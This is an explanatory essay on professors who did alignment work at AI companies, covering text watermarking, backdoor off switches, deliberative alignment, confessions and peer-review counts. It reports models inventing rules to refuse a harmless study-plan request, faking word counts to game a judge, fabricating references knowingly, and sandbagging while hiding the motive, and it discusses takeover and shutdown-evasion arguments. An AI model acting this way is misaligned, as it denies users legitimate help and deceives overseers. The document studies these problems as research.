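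Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, nonetheless wanted the mathematical definition of goodness. In their weekly calls, he would approve of whatever concrete project Aaronson described and then ask for the definition. Aaronson said he would keep thinking about it. Meanwhile, he looked for projects that addressed a real safety worry, could be used in current systems and could benefit from theory, though he had feared there weren't any.

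### How the watermark works

The idea came partly from trolls who were impersonating people on his blog. He realised that language models would make such impersonation much easier. Most of the misuses he could think of, from cheating on essays to mass propaganda, depend on hiding the model's part in the writing.

Aaronson chose to hide a statistical signal in the text OpenAI's models wrote, rather than have the company log all of it or train a classifier to recognise machine prose. Letting outsiders query a log might reveal what other customers had been doing, and a classifier becomes less accurate as models get better at imitating people.

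A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and then the company's server draws one at random. Aaronson left the probabilities alone and replaced the draw:

1. A cryptographic function takes a secret key, the last few tokens and a candidate token i, and returns a number rᵢ between 0 and 1. Without the key, these numbers look random.
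2. The server picks the candidate with the largest value of rᵢ^(1/pᵢ), where pᵢ is the model's probability for that token.

Say the model has written "The ball rolls down the" and gives "hill" a probability of 0.7, "slope" 0.2 and "road" 0.1. The function returns 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5 for them. Raising each number to the power of 1 divided by the token's probability gives about 0.48, 0.59 and 0.001, so the server chooses "slope", which has the highest result. An unlikely token can be chosen, but only if its number is very close to 1.

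Each token i keeps its original probability, pᵢ. The chance that rᵢ^(1/pᵢ) falls below x is x^pᵢ, so its density at x is pᵢ · x^(pᵢ−1). For token i to win with the value x, the values of all the other tokens must fall below x, which has probability x^(1−pᵢ) because the tokens' original probabilities add up to 1. The product of these two expressions is pᵢ for every x, so integrating over x from 0 to 1 gives token i a chance of exactly pᵢ of winning. Someone without the key gets text of the same quality as before, which surprised some of the people Aaronson explained it to.

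The detector needs the key and the text, but not the prompt or the model's probabilities. It recomputes r for every token and adds up ln(1/(1 − r)). In human-written text, r is as likely to be low as high, and each term averages 1. In watermarked text, the chosen tokens tend to have high values of r, which make the terms larger. "Slope", for instance, contributes ln(1/0.1), or 2.3.

Suppose the model always chooses between two equally likely tokens. The chosen token's r is then the larger of two random numbers, which raises the average term from 1 to 1.5. Over 100 tokens, human text scores about 100, with a standard deviation of about 10, while watermarked text scores about 150. That gap is five standard deviations, so the detector will rarely be wrong.

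Real text is more predictable than that. If only one token in ten is a coin toss and the rest are certain, the average rises to just 1.05, and the detector needs 10,000 tokens, a hundred times as many, to separate watermarked from ordinary text as clearly (10,500 against 10,000, give or take 100). Aaronson proved that, in general, the number of tokens needed grows as (1/δ²) · log(1/α), where δ is the average entropy per token, a measure of how unpredictable the model's choices are, and α is the error rate the user will tolerate. A list of the first 200 prime numbers can carry almost no watermark, since there is only one right way to continue it.

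Hendrik Kirchner, an engineer at OpenAI, built a working prototype of the watermark, and a few hundred tokens were enough for a reasonable signal. The watermark survives if somebody adds or deletes a few words or reorders sentences, because each term in the detection score depends only on a short run of tokens. It does not survive paraphrasing by another AI.

### What became of it

In May 2024, Aaronson wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that his plans for the last months of his leave included helping move the watermark toward deployment. OpenAI never deployed it. In a comment in *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More*, Aaronson said the reason, or part of it, was fear that customers would leave. That fear makes sense, because a student who wants to hide a chatbot's help has good reason to switch to a company that doesn't mark its text, so the first company to use a watermark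 risks losing customers.

Google DeepMind went ahead anyway with a very similar system, SynthID, though people have to apply for access to the detector. It is hard to say how much credit Aaronson should get, since other researchers had independently found some of the same ideas before he published his.

The watermark is a success as applied theory. It has an exact guarantee and a simple rule, and it works without anyone understanding what goes on inside the model. But it is a tool against misuse, since a model that writes a student's essay on request is doing what its user intended. The problem did not have to come from a forum, and solving it does not help anyone correct a machine that has the wrong goals.

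### A hidden off switch, and Minesweeper

Two of Aaronson's other ideas came much nearer to the forums' problems, and both stayed at an early stage.

The first concerned the off switch. Shafi Goldwasser, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and two colleagues had shown how to plant a backdoor in a simple neural network so that a secret input makes the network produce whatever the planter chose. Nobody can detect the backdoor without breaking a standard cryptographic assumption, even if they can see every parameter. This looked like bad news for anyone hoping to understand networks by inspecting them, but Aaronson proposed that developers use such a backdoor to shut an AI down. The AI might suspect that the backdoor was there, but could not remove it without rebuilding itself from scratch.

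The robot in the Berkeley group's off-switch game leaves its switch alone because it expects a better outcome if it defers to the human, whereas Aaronson's machine can't find its switch. Aaronson's approach has an advantage because the switch works even if the machine's beliefs about human values are completely wrong. Carey had shown that the Berkeley theorem fails in that case.

But the backdoor doesn't help with the rest of what Soares and colleagues asked for in 2015. If a machine builds a successor, the successor won't have the backdoor. The machine can also go after the people who hold the key. Aaronson joked about a screenplay in which robots torture humans to find out where they hid it. Armstrong had raised more or less the same objection in 2010 about the guard with the detonator. The proof covered only shallow networks, although Aaronson thought it plausible that deep ones would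 work too.

Aaronson called the second idea "Minesweeper learning", after the computer game in which one wrong click loses. Playing Minesweeper optimally is NP-hard, so theorists believe no fast algorithm can do it. As far as he knew, nobody had proved any interesting bound on a perfect player's chance of winning. He wasn't sure such a bound would help with AI safety.

When Aaronson announced the topic in June 2022, a commenter called Vanessa replied that she had been thinking about it for a while. She had found that near-optimal learning over long periods is NP-hard in dangerous environments and feasible in safe ones. She linked to a sketch on the Alignment Forum of an agent that starts from a policy known to be safe and gradually finds more safe actions. Its main flaw, she said, was that it would never take a long-term risk. At least one forum writer was therefore already doing complexity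 theory, so Aaronson's complaint about theology was too broad.

### "Formalize X"

Toward the end of his leave, Aaronson was asked under his May 2024 post which theoretical problems bear on AI safety. He replied that problems of the form "formalize X" are very common, but good problems where somebody has already formalised X and wants a definite conjecture proved or disproved are much rarer. He gave an example from a talk called "Circuit Conspiracies", about a type of open problem that arises both in interpreting neural networks and in designing experiments for early quantum computers.

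The remark explains much of his two years there. Complexity theorists are very good at the second kind of problem, but in alignment they were faced with the first kind, and Sutskever's request for a definition of goodness is the clearest example. The watermark was an exception because "detect this text" is easy to formalise.

AI has probably made the imbalance worse. If a model can settle in 15 minutes a problem that Madry had worked on for years, proofs are no longer the bottleneck, but people who can state the right theorem are still scarce. Tsimerman will presumably face the same problem.

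Aaronson had written that he expected always to be mainly an academic, and he returned to Texas with more support for alignment theory than he had ever had. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,650,000 over three years for his research on AI safety and complexity theory, according to the foundation Good Ventures. When he announced the grant in 2025, he had two doctoral students and several undergraduates working on alignment, and was advertising for more students and for postdocs. Their topics included interpretability, cryptographic backdoors and how models behave on data unlike their training data. He also wanted the group to be a "consulting shop" where anyone in alignment could bring a theoretical problem. Some members were already working closely with the Alignment Research Center, the Berkeley organisation that Paul Christiano founded.

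One skeptical reader of the announcement asked whether a theory of alignment could make progress without a theory of deep learning. Aaronson conceded that theory would play a smaller part than experiment, but repeated an argument from Sutskever and others that "we tried it and it worked" is not good enough when the concern is safety. Another reader worried that theorists were chasing practitioners' success and shaping their work to look important, and asked why proofs should be more useful here than engineering. Aaronson replied that theorists had created the foundations of modern cryptography, so it was worth finding out whether they could help with alignment too. That is fair, though cryptographers had the advantage of knowing quite early what a secure code was supposed to do.

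The move to OpenAI has produced few theorems so far. The university mainly gained a professor newly convinced that alignment was worth studying. By 2024 he was calling his years of avoiding the subject "a huge mistake", and he came back recruiting students for it.

### Deliberative alignment

Barak has worked part-time at Harvard and part-time at OpenAI since autumn 2025. His best-known alignment work is *Deliberative alignment*, an experimental paper with 15 authors. Melody Guan is listed first and Barak fifth.

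The method starts from a complaint about how companies had trained models to be safe. A company writes rules about what its model may say. Raters, or another AI, use the rules to label good and bad answers, and the model learns from the labels. It never sees the rules, so it has to guess them from examples, and it has to answer at once. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach the rules directly to a reasoning model, meaning one that writes out a chain of thought before it answers:

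1. Train the model to be helpful, with no safety data at all.
2. Take a prompt that raises a safety question, add the text of the relevant rules and let the model reason its way to an answer. A second model that knows the rules filters out the bad results.
3. Delete the rules from the prompt and train the model on what is left: the bare question, the reasoning that refers to the rules, and the answer. It learns to recall the rules from memory.
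4. Continue with reinforcement learning, in which a judge model with access to the rules scores the answers.

People write the rules but don't have to write or label answers. In OpenAI's example, a user asks in a simple letter-substitution code how a pornographic website can take payments that police can't trace, and tells the model not to print the decoded message. The model decodes it, writes in its reasoning that the user is trying to trick it, goes through the policy on helping people break the law, and refuses.

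The results for o1, one of the first models OpenAI trained this way, come from the safety report OpenAI published with it (2024). GPT-4o is an earlier model that answers without a chain of thought.

| Test | Error | GPT-4o, % | o1, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard requests for forbidden content | Unsafe answer | 28.7 | 8 |
| Toxic conversations with real users | Unsafe answer | 5.5 | 2 |
| Harmless questions that sound dangerous | Refusal | 7.6 | 6 |
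| Pictures with text | Unsafe answer | 1 | 4 |
| Pictures with text | Needless refusal | 52 | 4 |

On text, o1 gave fewer unsafe answers than GPT-4o and also refused fewer harmless questions, so it did not become safer just by refusing more. With pictures, it was slightly less safe but no longer refused half of all harmless requests, as GPT-4o had. The comparison can't show how much of this is due to deliberative alignment, because o1 differs from GPT-4o in other ways, most obviously in its ability to reason. When OpenAI released o3-mini the following month, it credited deliberative alignment for that model's ability to reason about safety policies (OpenAI, 2025).

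The same safety report suggests that a model that recalls rules from memory can also recall rules that don't exist. OpenAI used a monitor to check about 100,000 chains of thought for signs of deception, and it flagged 0.17% of them. In about half of the flagged cases, the model had made up a policy and then withheld information to obey it. When one user asked for help with a study plan for a Chinese university, the model decided that this was academic "doping" and refused. In another quarter of the flagged cases, the model made something up, typically a reference, and its reasoning indicated that it knew it was doing so. The monitor was right only 92% of the time in a small test, so it can't reliably measure rates this low.

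### What forum writers made of it

The closest predecessor of deliberative alignment is Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which an AI labels answers according to written principles. *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, describes deliberative alignment as constitutional AI plus chain of thought. Neither method draws much on the forums' theoretical work.

The forum objection to deliberative alignment was to using it as a company's main alignment strategy. In *On deliberative alignment*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the method good work and an excellent way to get a model to follow rules, but said that relying on it as the main strategy would "scare the hell out of me". He argued that it makes an AI that already means well less likely to slip up, but makes one that doesn't mean well better at reasoning its way to the wrong thing.

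Mowshowitz's more specific worry was the order of the steps. OpenAI first builds a capable model with no safety training, then uses that model's reasoning to produce the material meant to make it safe. A model that already had its own goals and understood the process would have reason to protect those goals while producing that material. OpenAI checks the results against people's judgments afterwards, but those checks will miss any problems people can't see.

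This complaint seems right about the method but somewhat unfair. OpenAI tested whether o1 obeys a content policy under attack, and o1 does so better than its predecessor. The company's post does not show that the method would work on a model that was hiding its aims, because none of the experiments involved such a model. Academics have meanwhile taken up the method as a way to make models follow content policies. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, proposed a version that adds cases to the rules, roughly as a common-law court does.

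### Confessions

Barak's next project came closer to Mowshowitz's worry, since it deals with models that do something wrong and hide it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the design. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to produce a second output, called a confession. The confession lists every stated or implied instruction the answer should have followed, whether the model followed each one, and anything it was unsure about.

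A separate judge scores the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheats on a test and admits it keeps the reward it got by cheating and earns another for the admission. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare this to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in, in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*.

Barak and colleagues argue that the model has reason to be honest with the second judge because it is easier to get the truth accepted than a lie, though they don't claim that this judge is any harder to fool than the first. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance. A model that maximises reward will use the trick. In its confession, it could insist that its code is genuine, which might fool the judge half the time. Or it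 could point to the trick, which is easy to describe and verify. If the judge accepts the truth more than half the time, the honest confession earns more reward on average.

Debate rests on a very similar bet, except that here the model exposes itself and no opponent is needed.

OpenAI tested the idea by training a version of GPT-5 Thinking with a judge that was bad at counting. One task was to write a chef's letter in sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to put "(12)" after a sentence of 11 words, and the judge accepted the false count. As training went on, the judge got worse at spotting failures in the letters. The same judge scored the confessions, but they became more accurate, until they reported nearly all of the model's failures.

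In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That percentage is a share of all cases, not just those where the model misbehaved. If it misbehaved 40% of the time, for example, it would fail to confess about one offence in nine. OpenAI found that most failures to confess came from real confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model failed to detect its mistake.

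Barak and colleagues compared the model's confessions before and after a newer round of training and found that they improved on most tests but seemed to get worse on one. In that test, the model learns that it will not be deployed if it scores above 50%, which gives it a reason to fail on purpose, or "sandbag". It usually admitted giving wrong answers, but not that it had done so to stay below the threshold. Barak and colleagues regard most of these as borderline cases, and strictly speaking they are. But the motive is what a safety team would most want to know, and what forum writers had always expected a dangerous system to conceal.

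In a first comparison, reading a model's chain of thought often worked better than reading its confession, although the tests measured things confessions weren't designed to reveal, such as the influence of a hint. A chain of thought can also reveal problems nobody thought to ask about. But confessions still work on a model that writes no chain of thought, and the judge doesn't need to know the right answer, so a company can train them alongside everything else. Barak and colleagues hope this will make spending on alignment grow in step with spending on capabilities.

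OpenAI says that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it. It also calls the work a proof of concept that used little computing power.

### A professor on LessWrong

In 2015, "Corrigibility" brought a forum problem to an academic workshop. Barak has instead taken his arguments to the forum. His LessWrong page lists more than a dozen essays since November 2022, including "Why I am not a longtermist" and "Six Thoughts on AI Safety", and a request for suggestions for his Harvard course. The first essay argued in its title that AI won't take over the world by playing "3-dimensional chess", and it drew 97 comments. Readers have not been hostile, and the post on confessions has the highest score of all the posts.

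The sharpest exchange followed his September 2025 post on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, first author of the corrigibility paper. The book argues that researchers can learn from their methods' failures only until AI becomes able to kill everyone. After that, nobody would survive a failure to learn from it, so the methods would have to work the first time, in conditions where nobody could have tested them.

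A passage from the book's online supplement, which appears in the comments on *A non review of if anyone builds it everyone dies*, gives the example of a colleague called Bob. You are thinking of making Bob dictator of the country, so you first try him as mock dictator of a small town. He behaves well, but the townspeople could have beaten him up if he hadn't, so you have learned little about how he would behave with an army.

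Barak's side replied that there will be many Bobs. One generation will do an intern's work, the next a junior employee's, and later ones will run teams, then perhaps a town and a province. The disaster in the book would require all of them to hide their intentions perfectly while they were still imperfect at everything else. If people do fail, it will be because they "had many shots and missed them all". If superintelligence needs an entirely different technology, so that today's lessons don't carry over, it is probably further off than the book suggests.

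Aaronson had made nearly the same argument to Filan two years earlier. He expected AI to be bad at lying before it was good at it, and cited a model that someone had asked to write a sorting program with a hidden quirk about the number five. The model named the crucial condition "not five", although the condition checked for five. Aaronson said the model's ability to deceive was at preschool level. He agreed that humanity was probably doomed if AI became good at lying all at once, but he saw no useful work to do on that assumption.

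Several commenters were unpersuaded:

- A system clever enough to take over would also be clever enough not to try early and badly. The clumsy liars that researchers catch are a different population from the one that matters.
- Researchers can fix every scheme they notice, but their improved monitoring gets its final test only when an AI really could win, and nobody can repeat that test.
- The warnings are already here, and companies patch each one without touching the cause. One commenter wanted models to score close to zero on today's safety failures before anyone built stronger ones. Another answered that pushing failure rates down is just what makes researchers feel they are making progress.

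Barak's side also conceded that people might "explain away" the failures they see, and that once AI runs much of the world's infrastructure, all the systems revolting at once could cause damage as severe as extinction.

One commenter on the forum disagreed with the book, pointing out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Two situations can differ in ways that don't matter, and the book's argument is too abstract to show that this difference matters.

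Barak has the better argument on whether there will be warnings. The made-up references, fake word counts and deliberate failures in OpenAI's own tests are small deceptions by models nowhere near able to take over anything, and researchers caught them. The last step of his case is weaker, because if a model behaves differently when it believes the stakes are real, a long record of good behaviour at lower stakes is poor evidence, however smoothly the stakes rise. Confessions would be a good way to find out whether models do this if the models also confessed their motives, but in the sandbagging test they mostly didn't.

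## Did the professors' alignment work still go through peer review?

Barak made his case for confessions on OpenAI's alignment blog and linked to it from LessWrong, and neither has referees. His Harvard papers on machine learning took the usual academic path through refereed conferences, of which the main ones are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. One paper, on training language models when data is scarce, was a runner-up for an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS 2023, according to his publication list.

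Bowman, Grosse and Dragan mostly published their work with university colleagues at refereed conferences or in journals, but their work with company colleagues often appeared only as a preprint or on a web page. Bowman and Grosse don't seem to have published much on alignment before they moved, so the moves could not have reduced their refereed alignment work by much. Grosse has published more refereed alignment papers since he began working with Anthropic than before.

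### Counting Grosse's papers

The count below covers only Grosse's papers, from 2020 to 2025, because no other professor's record is complete enough. It combines two lists. His entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Roger B. Grosse*, lists both preprints and refereed versions but has no conference papers from 2025. His own University of Toronto list, *Publications*, has four from that year but leaves out most of what he wrote with large Anthropic teams.

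- A paper counts as alignment if it is about supervising AI systems, finding, predicting or preventing bad behaviour, looking inside models, or tracing what a model does to its training data. General work on training methods, uncertainty and game theory doesn't count. Some of these calls are debatable.
- A paper counts as Anthropic's if Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders, is among its authors. This is crude, but he is on every paper with a large Anthropic team and on none of the others.
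- The delay runs from the month of the first preprint to the month of the conference.

| Paper (short title) | Anthropic's? | First preprint | Refereed venue | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prover-Verifier Games | No | August 2021 | None listed | – |
| If Influence Functions are the Answer | No | September 2022 | NeurIPS 2022 | 3 |
| Toy Models of Superposition | Yes | September 2022 | None listed | – |
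| Model-Written Evaluations | Yes | December 2022 | ACL Findings 2023 | 7 |
| Studying Large Language Model Generalization | Yes | August 2023 | None listed | – |
| Sleeper Agents | Yes | January 2024 | None listed | – |
| Approximate Unrolling | No | May 2024 | NeurIPS 2024 | 7 |
| What is Your Data Worth to GPT? | No | May 2024 | NeurIPS 2025 | 19 |
| Connecting the Dots | No | June 2024 | NeurIPS 2024 | 6 |
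| Many-shot Jailbreaking | Yes | None listed | NeurIPS 2024 | Unknown |
| Sabotage Evaluations | Yes | October 2024 | None listed | – |
| Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors | Yes | February 2025 | None listed | – |
| Through a Steerable Lens | No | June 2025 | None listed | – |
| Distributional Training Data Attribution | No | June 2025 | NeurIPS 2025 | 6 |
| Better Training Data Attribution | No | July 2025 | NeurIPS 2025 | 5 |
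| Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs | No | October 2025 | NeurIPS 2025 | 2 |

Referees accepted two of the seven Anthropic papers and seven of the nine others. The real gap may be smaller, because three of the Anthropic preprints date from 2024 or 2025 and neither list would show whether a conference accepted them in 2025. Grosse's own list omits even the two accepted Anthropic papers. If all three preprints were accepted, the Anthropic total would rise to five of seven. The 2023 influence-function study is more likely to still be a preprint, because Grosse still lists it as one.

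When a paper was published later than its preprint, the gap was usually about six months. This gap doesn't reliably show how long peer review took, because researchers often post a preprint when they submit the paper, or even after a conference has accepted it. That almost certainly explains the two-month gap. "What is Your Data Worth to GPT?" was published 19 months after its preprint, by which time anyone interested could have read it.

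Grosse's refereed papers fell from 21 in 2020–2022 to 14 in 2023–2025, but those on alignment rose from one to eight. He published fewer on subjects such as data compression and optimisation. The earlier total also includes ten papers from 2021, an unusually busy year.

The starting point is also unclear. Grosse's first preprint with an Anthropic team came out in September 2022, the same month as the only refereed alignment paper in the earlier period, and in December 2023 he still called himself a visiting researcher at the company. Before September 2022, his only alignment work in that decade was the prover-verifier paper, about training a model to give answers that a weaker one can check. Neither list gives a venue for it.

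### Bowman, Dragan and Barak

The other three records have too many gaps for a before-and-after count, but the papers whose outlets are clear follow the same pattern. Bowman co-wrote five of the seven Anthropic papers in the table, including the two that referees accepted. His dblp page also lists two 2024 papers in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a refereed journal. One is about language models contradicting themselves in multi-step reasoning, and the other is about training them on written feedback. Kyunghyun Cho, an NYU colleague, co-wrote both.

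The bibliography page *Anca D. Dragan* lists two pieces of her DeepMind work, the Gemma Scope tools and an evaluation of dangerous capabilities, as preprints. It also lists two conference papers from her Berkeley work. One, on assisting people without first inferring what they want, appeared at NeurIPS 2024. The other, on personalising a model's answers, was a preprint in 2024 and an ICLR paper in 2025. A July 2025 preprint listed on dblp, on reading models' chains of thought to catch bad behaviour, has authors from several organisations, including Rohin Shah of DeepMind.

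*Boaz Barak*, a page on the same bibliography site, lists at least 108 of Barak's papers since 1999. Its entries from his time at OpenAI include the safety report on o1, a study of whether longer reasoning makes a model harder to attack, and a stress test of training against scheming. All of them are listed as preprints. His peer-reviewed machine learning papers from 2023 and 2024 are about how networks learn, not alignment.

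The word "still" in the question fits only Dragan, who had a peer-reviewed alignment paper long before she joined DeepMind. Her university work also kept going to conferences.

Career incentives probably explain most of the split. Doctoral students need refereed papers to get academic jobs, and Juhan Bae, Grosse's student, was first author of two of the seven papers that passed peer review. Company researchers already have jobs, and their managers can judge their work without waiting for a conference to review it.

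### Blogs, system cards and preprints

Much of the companies' alignment research now appears first in one of four places.

The most familiar place to publish without peer review is arXiv, a server where researchers post preprints. Its moderators check that a submission is on topic and looks like research, but they don't check whether it is right.

The company alignment blogs get even less outside review. Anthropic and OpenAI each run one, separate from the main company news, for results too small or too recent for a full paper. Colleagues and whoever has to approve the release check a post before it goes up. They may be excellent critics, and often know the experiment better than any referee could, but they work for the company whose model the post is about.

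A system card is the report a company publishes with a new model, describing what it tested and found. Its deadline is therefore the product launch. Outside testers sometimes contribute results, but nobody outside the company can send the report back for more experiments, as a peer reviewer can.

On LessWrong, readers comment after publication, and their comments can be quick and useful. Finke's blog post *how much of ai labs research is safety* used a language model to judge from titles whether 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from DeepMind's index were about safety. Anthropic's share of safety work seemed to be falling steadily. A reader pointed out that the count had left out Anthropic's alignment blog and listed more than a dozen items that appeared there but not on the main research page, including a joint evaluation exercise with OpenAI and sketches of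 how to argue that a dangerous model is safe. Finke agreed that the count needed a second version and published the classifications.

A journal would have taken months to do that, but the reader had Claude compile the list, so somebody should check the correction too. Another commenter thought the exercise was hopeless because the companies publish so little of their work on frontier models that public output can't show how much of that work is about safety.

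### What a referee would add

Forum commenters tend to argue about whether an idea could work on a dangerous system. Conference referees are more likely to ask for a missing comparison, a milder claim or a proper account of earlier research, and a paper must satisfy the conference to get in. OpenAI's safety report on o1 compared the model with GPT-4o, but that comparison couldn't isolate the effect of deliberative alignment. A referee would probably have asked for a comparison of the same model trained with and without it.

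For the first sandwiching experiment, a referee would probably have asked for averages with and without the excluded participants.

Referees read a paper but don't rerun its experiments, and they couldn't rerun them on an unreleased model. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes a pilot study that coded alignment papers for signs of good scientific practice. None of the papers had independent verification, and none of those on human feedback or the inner workings of models tested the worst case. Submitting every company blog post to NeurIPS would not have fixed either problem. The pilot was a trial run for a larger count, so the exact rates may change.

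Academics can also test a company's claims without any referee being involved, as the researchers in Singapore did with influence functions.

The lack of peer review is more worrying for documents that companies might use to justify releasing a model, such as safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) surveys safety cases for alignment from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and others, and reports that none of the work it cites had gone through formal peer review. It suggests this is probably because frontier AI developers work to short deadlines. That is understandable, but a referee can find flaws in a safety case's argument without access to the model.

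### Counts for the whole field

Peer-reviewed safety research has grown sharply since 2020. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language and AI ethics. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. The total number of papers nearly tripled over the same period, from 6,946 to 20,160, so the number of safety papers grew from roughly 35 to 1,290.

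Silva's definition is wider than alignment and includes attempts to interpret or secure very capable systems, as well as research on misuse and catastrophic risk. The count was part of a critique. Silva argues that safety research ignores racial harm, and finds that only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race. Silva also finds that 94% of the safety papers referees accepted relied on automated metrics, so very few can have resembled the NYU debate study, which involved months of human argument.

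In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared papers from five companies and six American universities, including Berkeley, NYU, MIT and Carnegie Mellon, between January 2020 and March 2025. They used a language model to sort the papers and found 1,178 on safety and reliability, 795 with university authors and 383 with company authors. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for this work than any of the six universities.

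In generative AI as a whole, company papers averaged 78 citations and university papers 22, with credit for each paper divided among its authors' institutions. The data left out an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations and would have widened the gap. All the OpenAI papers that were counted had 17,709 citations combined.

These figures measure influence, and a highly cited paper may never have been peer reviewed. Strauss and colleagues included research posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites alongside conference papers. They collected Anthropic's work from its website because OpenAlex, the open database they used for everybody else, contained no Anthropic papers. They also gave each author a single institution per paper, so a professor with posts at both NYU and Anthropic would count for only one of them. Their data can't show how the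 professors' double affiliations affected the universities or the companies.

An earlier study shows what the companies chose to write up. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, looked for papers on developing AI safely that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. A paper qualified if it was on a company's website or if its first author gave one of the companies as an affiliation. They found 80:

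| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Improving human feedback, including debate | 31 |
| Working out what happens inside models | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Safety by design | 2 |
| Making models forget dangerous knowledge | 2 |
| Deliberately building misaligned models to study | 1 |
| Interactions between AI systems | 0 |
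| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0 |

Eighty papers in 31 months is not many for three companies of that size. Delaney and colleagues left out public work that wasn't a paper, including most blog posts. They also had to correct their first version because an error in their code had dropped some relevant papers. Their count of zero papers on control is also out of date, since DeepMind's safety team has been putting monitors on the agents that Google's own staff use.

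### Publication rules inside the companies

Some research is never released in any form, and Delaney and colleagues give several possible reasons. A safety technique may also make a model more useful, so publishing it would help competitors. Details of a defence may help attackers or a foreign government. Sometimes nobody wants to take the trouble to write a paper.

Google DeepMind's publication rules seem to have become stricter. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that public AI research fell across the institutions they studied between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at DeepMind. In spring 2025 the Financial Times described new restrictions there, citing seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often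 had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that the company also blocked some papers entirely, including comparisons that made its Gemini models look bad.

All three outlets were passing on the same newspaper report, so they amount to one source. The report was also about generative AI in general, and a six-month wait hardly matters for a theorem about reward hacking. The blocked comparisons are more troubling. A paper showing that Gemini is easier to trick than a rival model is a safety result, but it is also the sort of comparison the company reportedly didn't want published. Finke mentions acquaintances on DeepMind's safety side who have found it harder to get permission to publish. That is hearsay, but it also suggests that the company is restricting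 what its researchers can say. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) similarly reports frustration among DeepMind's London staff at legally binding limits on what they may say.

Outside evaluators are closer to being referees for frontier models than conference reviewers are, because they can use the model. The companies have also tried to limit what these evaluators can publish. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2026 that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed within days. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people who said both companies had sought significant control over publication in their talks with evaluators.

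The companies say they worry that evaluators working inside one laboratory could carry its secrets to another. One proposal was to have company employees watch the evaluators work. The worry isn't unreasonable, but another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that evaluators can need the same information a company regards as secret to judge the risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. A conference referee has no power over a company's trade secrets, but the company can't edit the referee's review.

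### Can the moves explain any of this?

Too much else changed after 2022 for a before-and-after comparison to be conclusive. Language models became the main subject of machine learning, so professors who had never moved to a company started writing about them too. Funders put more money into alignment, including Grosse's fellowship and Aaronson's grant in Texas. The conferences also grew, but that explains only a small part of the rise in safety papers. If safety had kept its 2020 share, Silva's ten conferences would have accepted about 100 safety papers in 2025 instead of nearly 1,300.

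Judging by Grosse's papers, the employer matters a good deal to whether work is refereed. Seven of his nine papers outside Anthropic were refereed, compared with two, or at most five, of his seven with the company. Comparing these two sets is in some ways a better test than comparing him with a professor who stayed on campus, because both sets come from one person in the same years, while another professor would also have had different students, topics and ambitions.

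Even so, Anthropic would probably have produced most of those seven papers without him, and would have treated them the same way. Grosse is one of dozens of authors on several of them. The exception is the influence-function study, where he is the first author and much of the theory came from Toronto. He and Bae had published their previous paper on the subject at NeurIPS. If they had stayed on campus, they would probably have submitted the next one there too, with a much smaller model and without the result about shutdown. If the moves took any important paper out of peer review, it was this one. Several follow-up papers did go through peer review, including those on unrolling and on better approximations of the inverse matrix.

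Company publications may also have sent more alignment work to peer review by making problems discussed on forums respectable. In 2015, a doctoral student who wanted to work on shutdown had a workshop paper and some blog posts to cite. By 2025, a student could cite experiments from three of the best-known AI laboratories, and a referee would find it hard to call the subject imaginary. Academics have followed up the companies' work on debate, influence functions and deliberative alignment, sometimes showing that the methods don't work very well. Interpretability and the training of aligned models, which dominated the companies' papers up to 2024, are also the largest safety subjects at the main machine learning conferences, where control is hardly represented.

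The match doesn't prove which group led, since both may have picked the problems on which it was easiest to get results. Strauss and colleagues suggest that concern about existential risk spread through the companies first and "eventually academia too", and name Russell's centre at Berkeley as one of the routes. The dates don't fit that very well, because "The Off-Switch Game", which addressed a problem from the forums, passed peer review before Anthropic existed.

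The companies could add scale and fame, and the professors who joined them were well placed to bring both back to the conferences. One of Grosse's NeurIPS 2025 papers examines how chance variation in training affects attempts to trace a model's behaviour to its data. Its co-authors include David Krueger, the professor who recalled that most academics had until recently thought alignment "very fringe".

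## Who trained new alignment researchers after the moves?

Students wrote many of the peer-reviewed alignment papers, so the supply of such papers depends on who supervises doctorates. Professors who go on leave usually keep supervising their current students, so the people who lose out are those who haven't applied yet.

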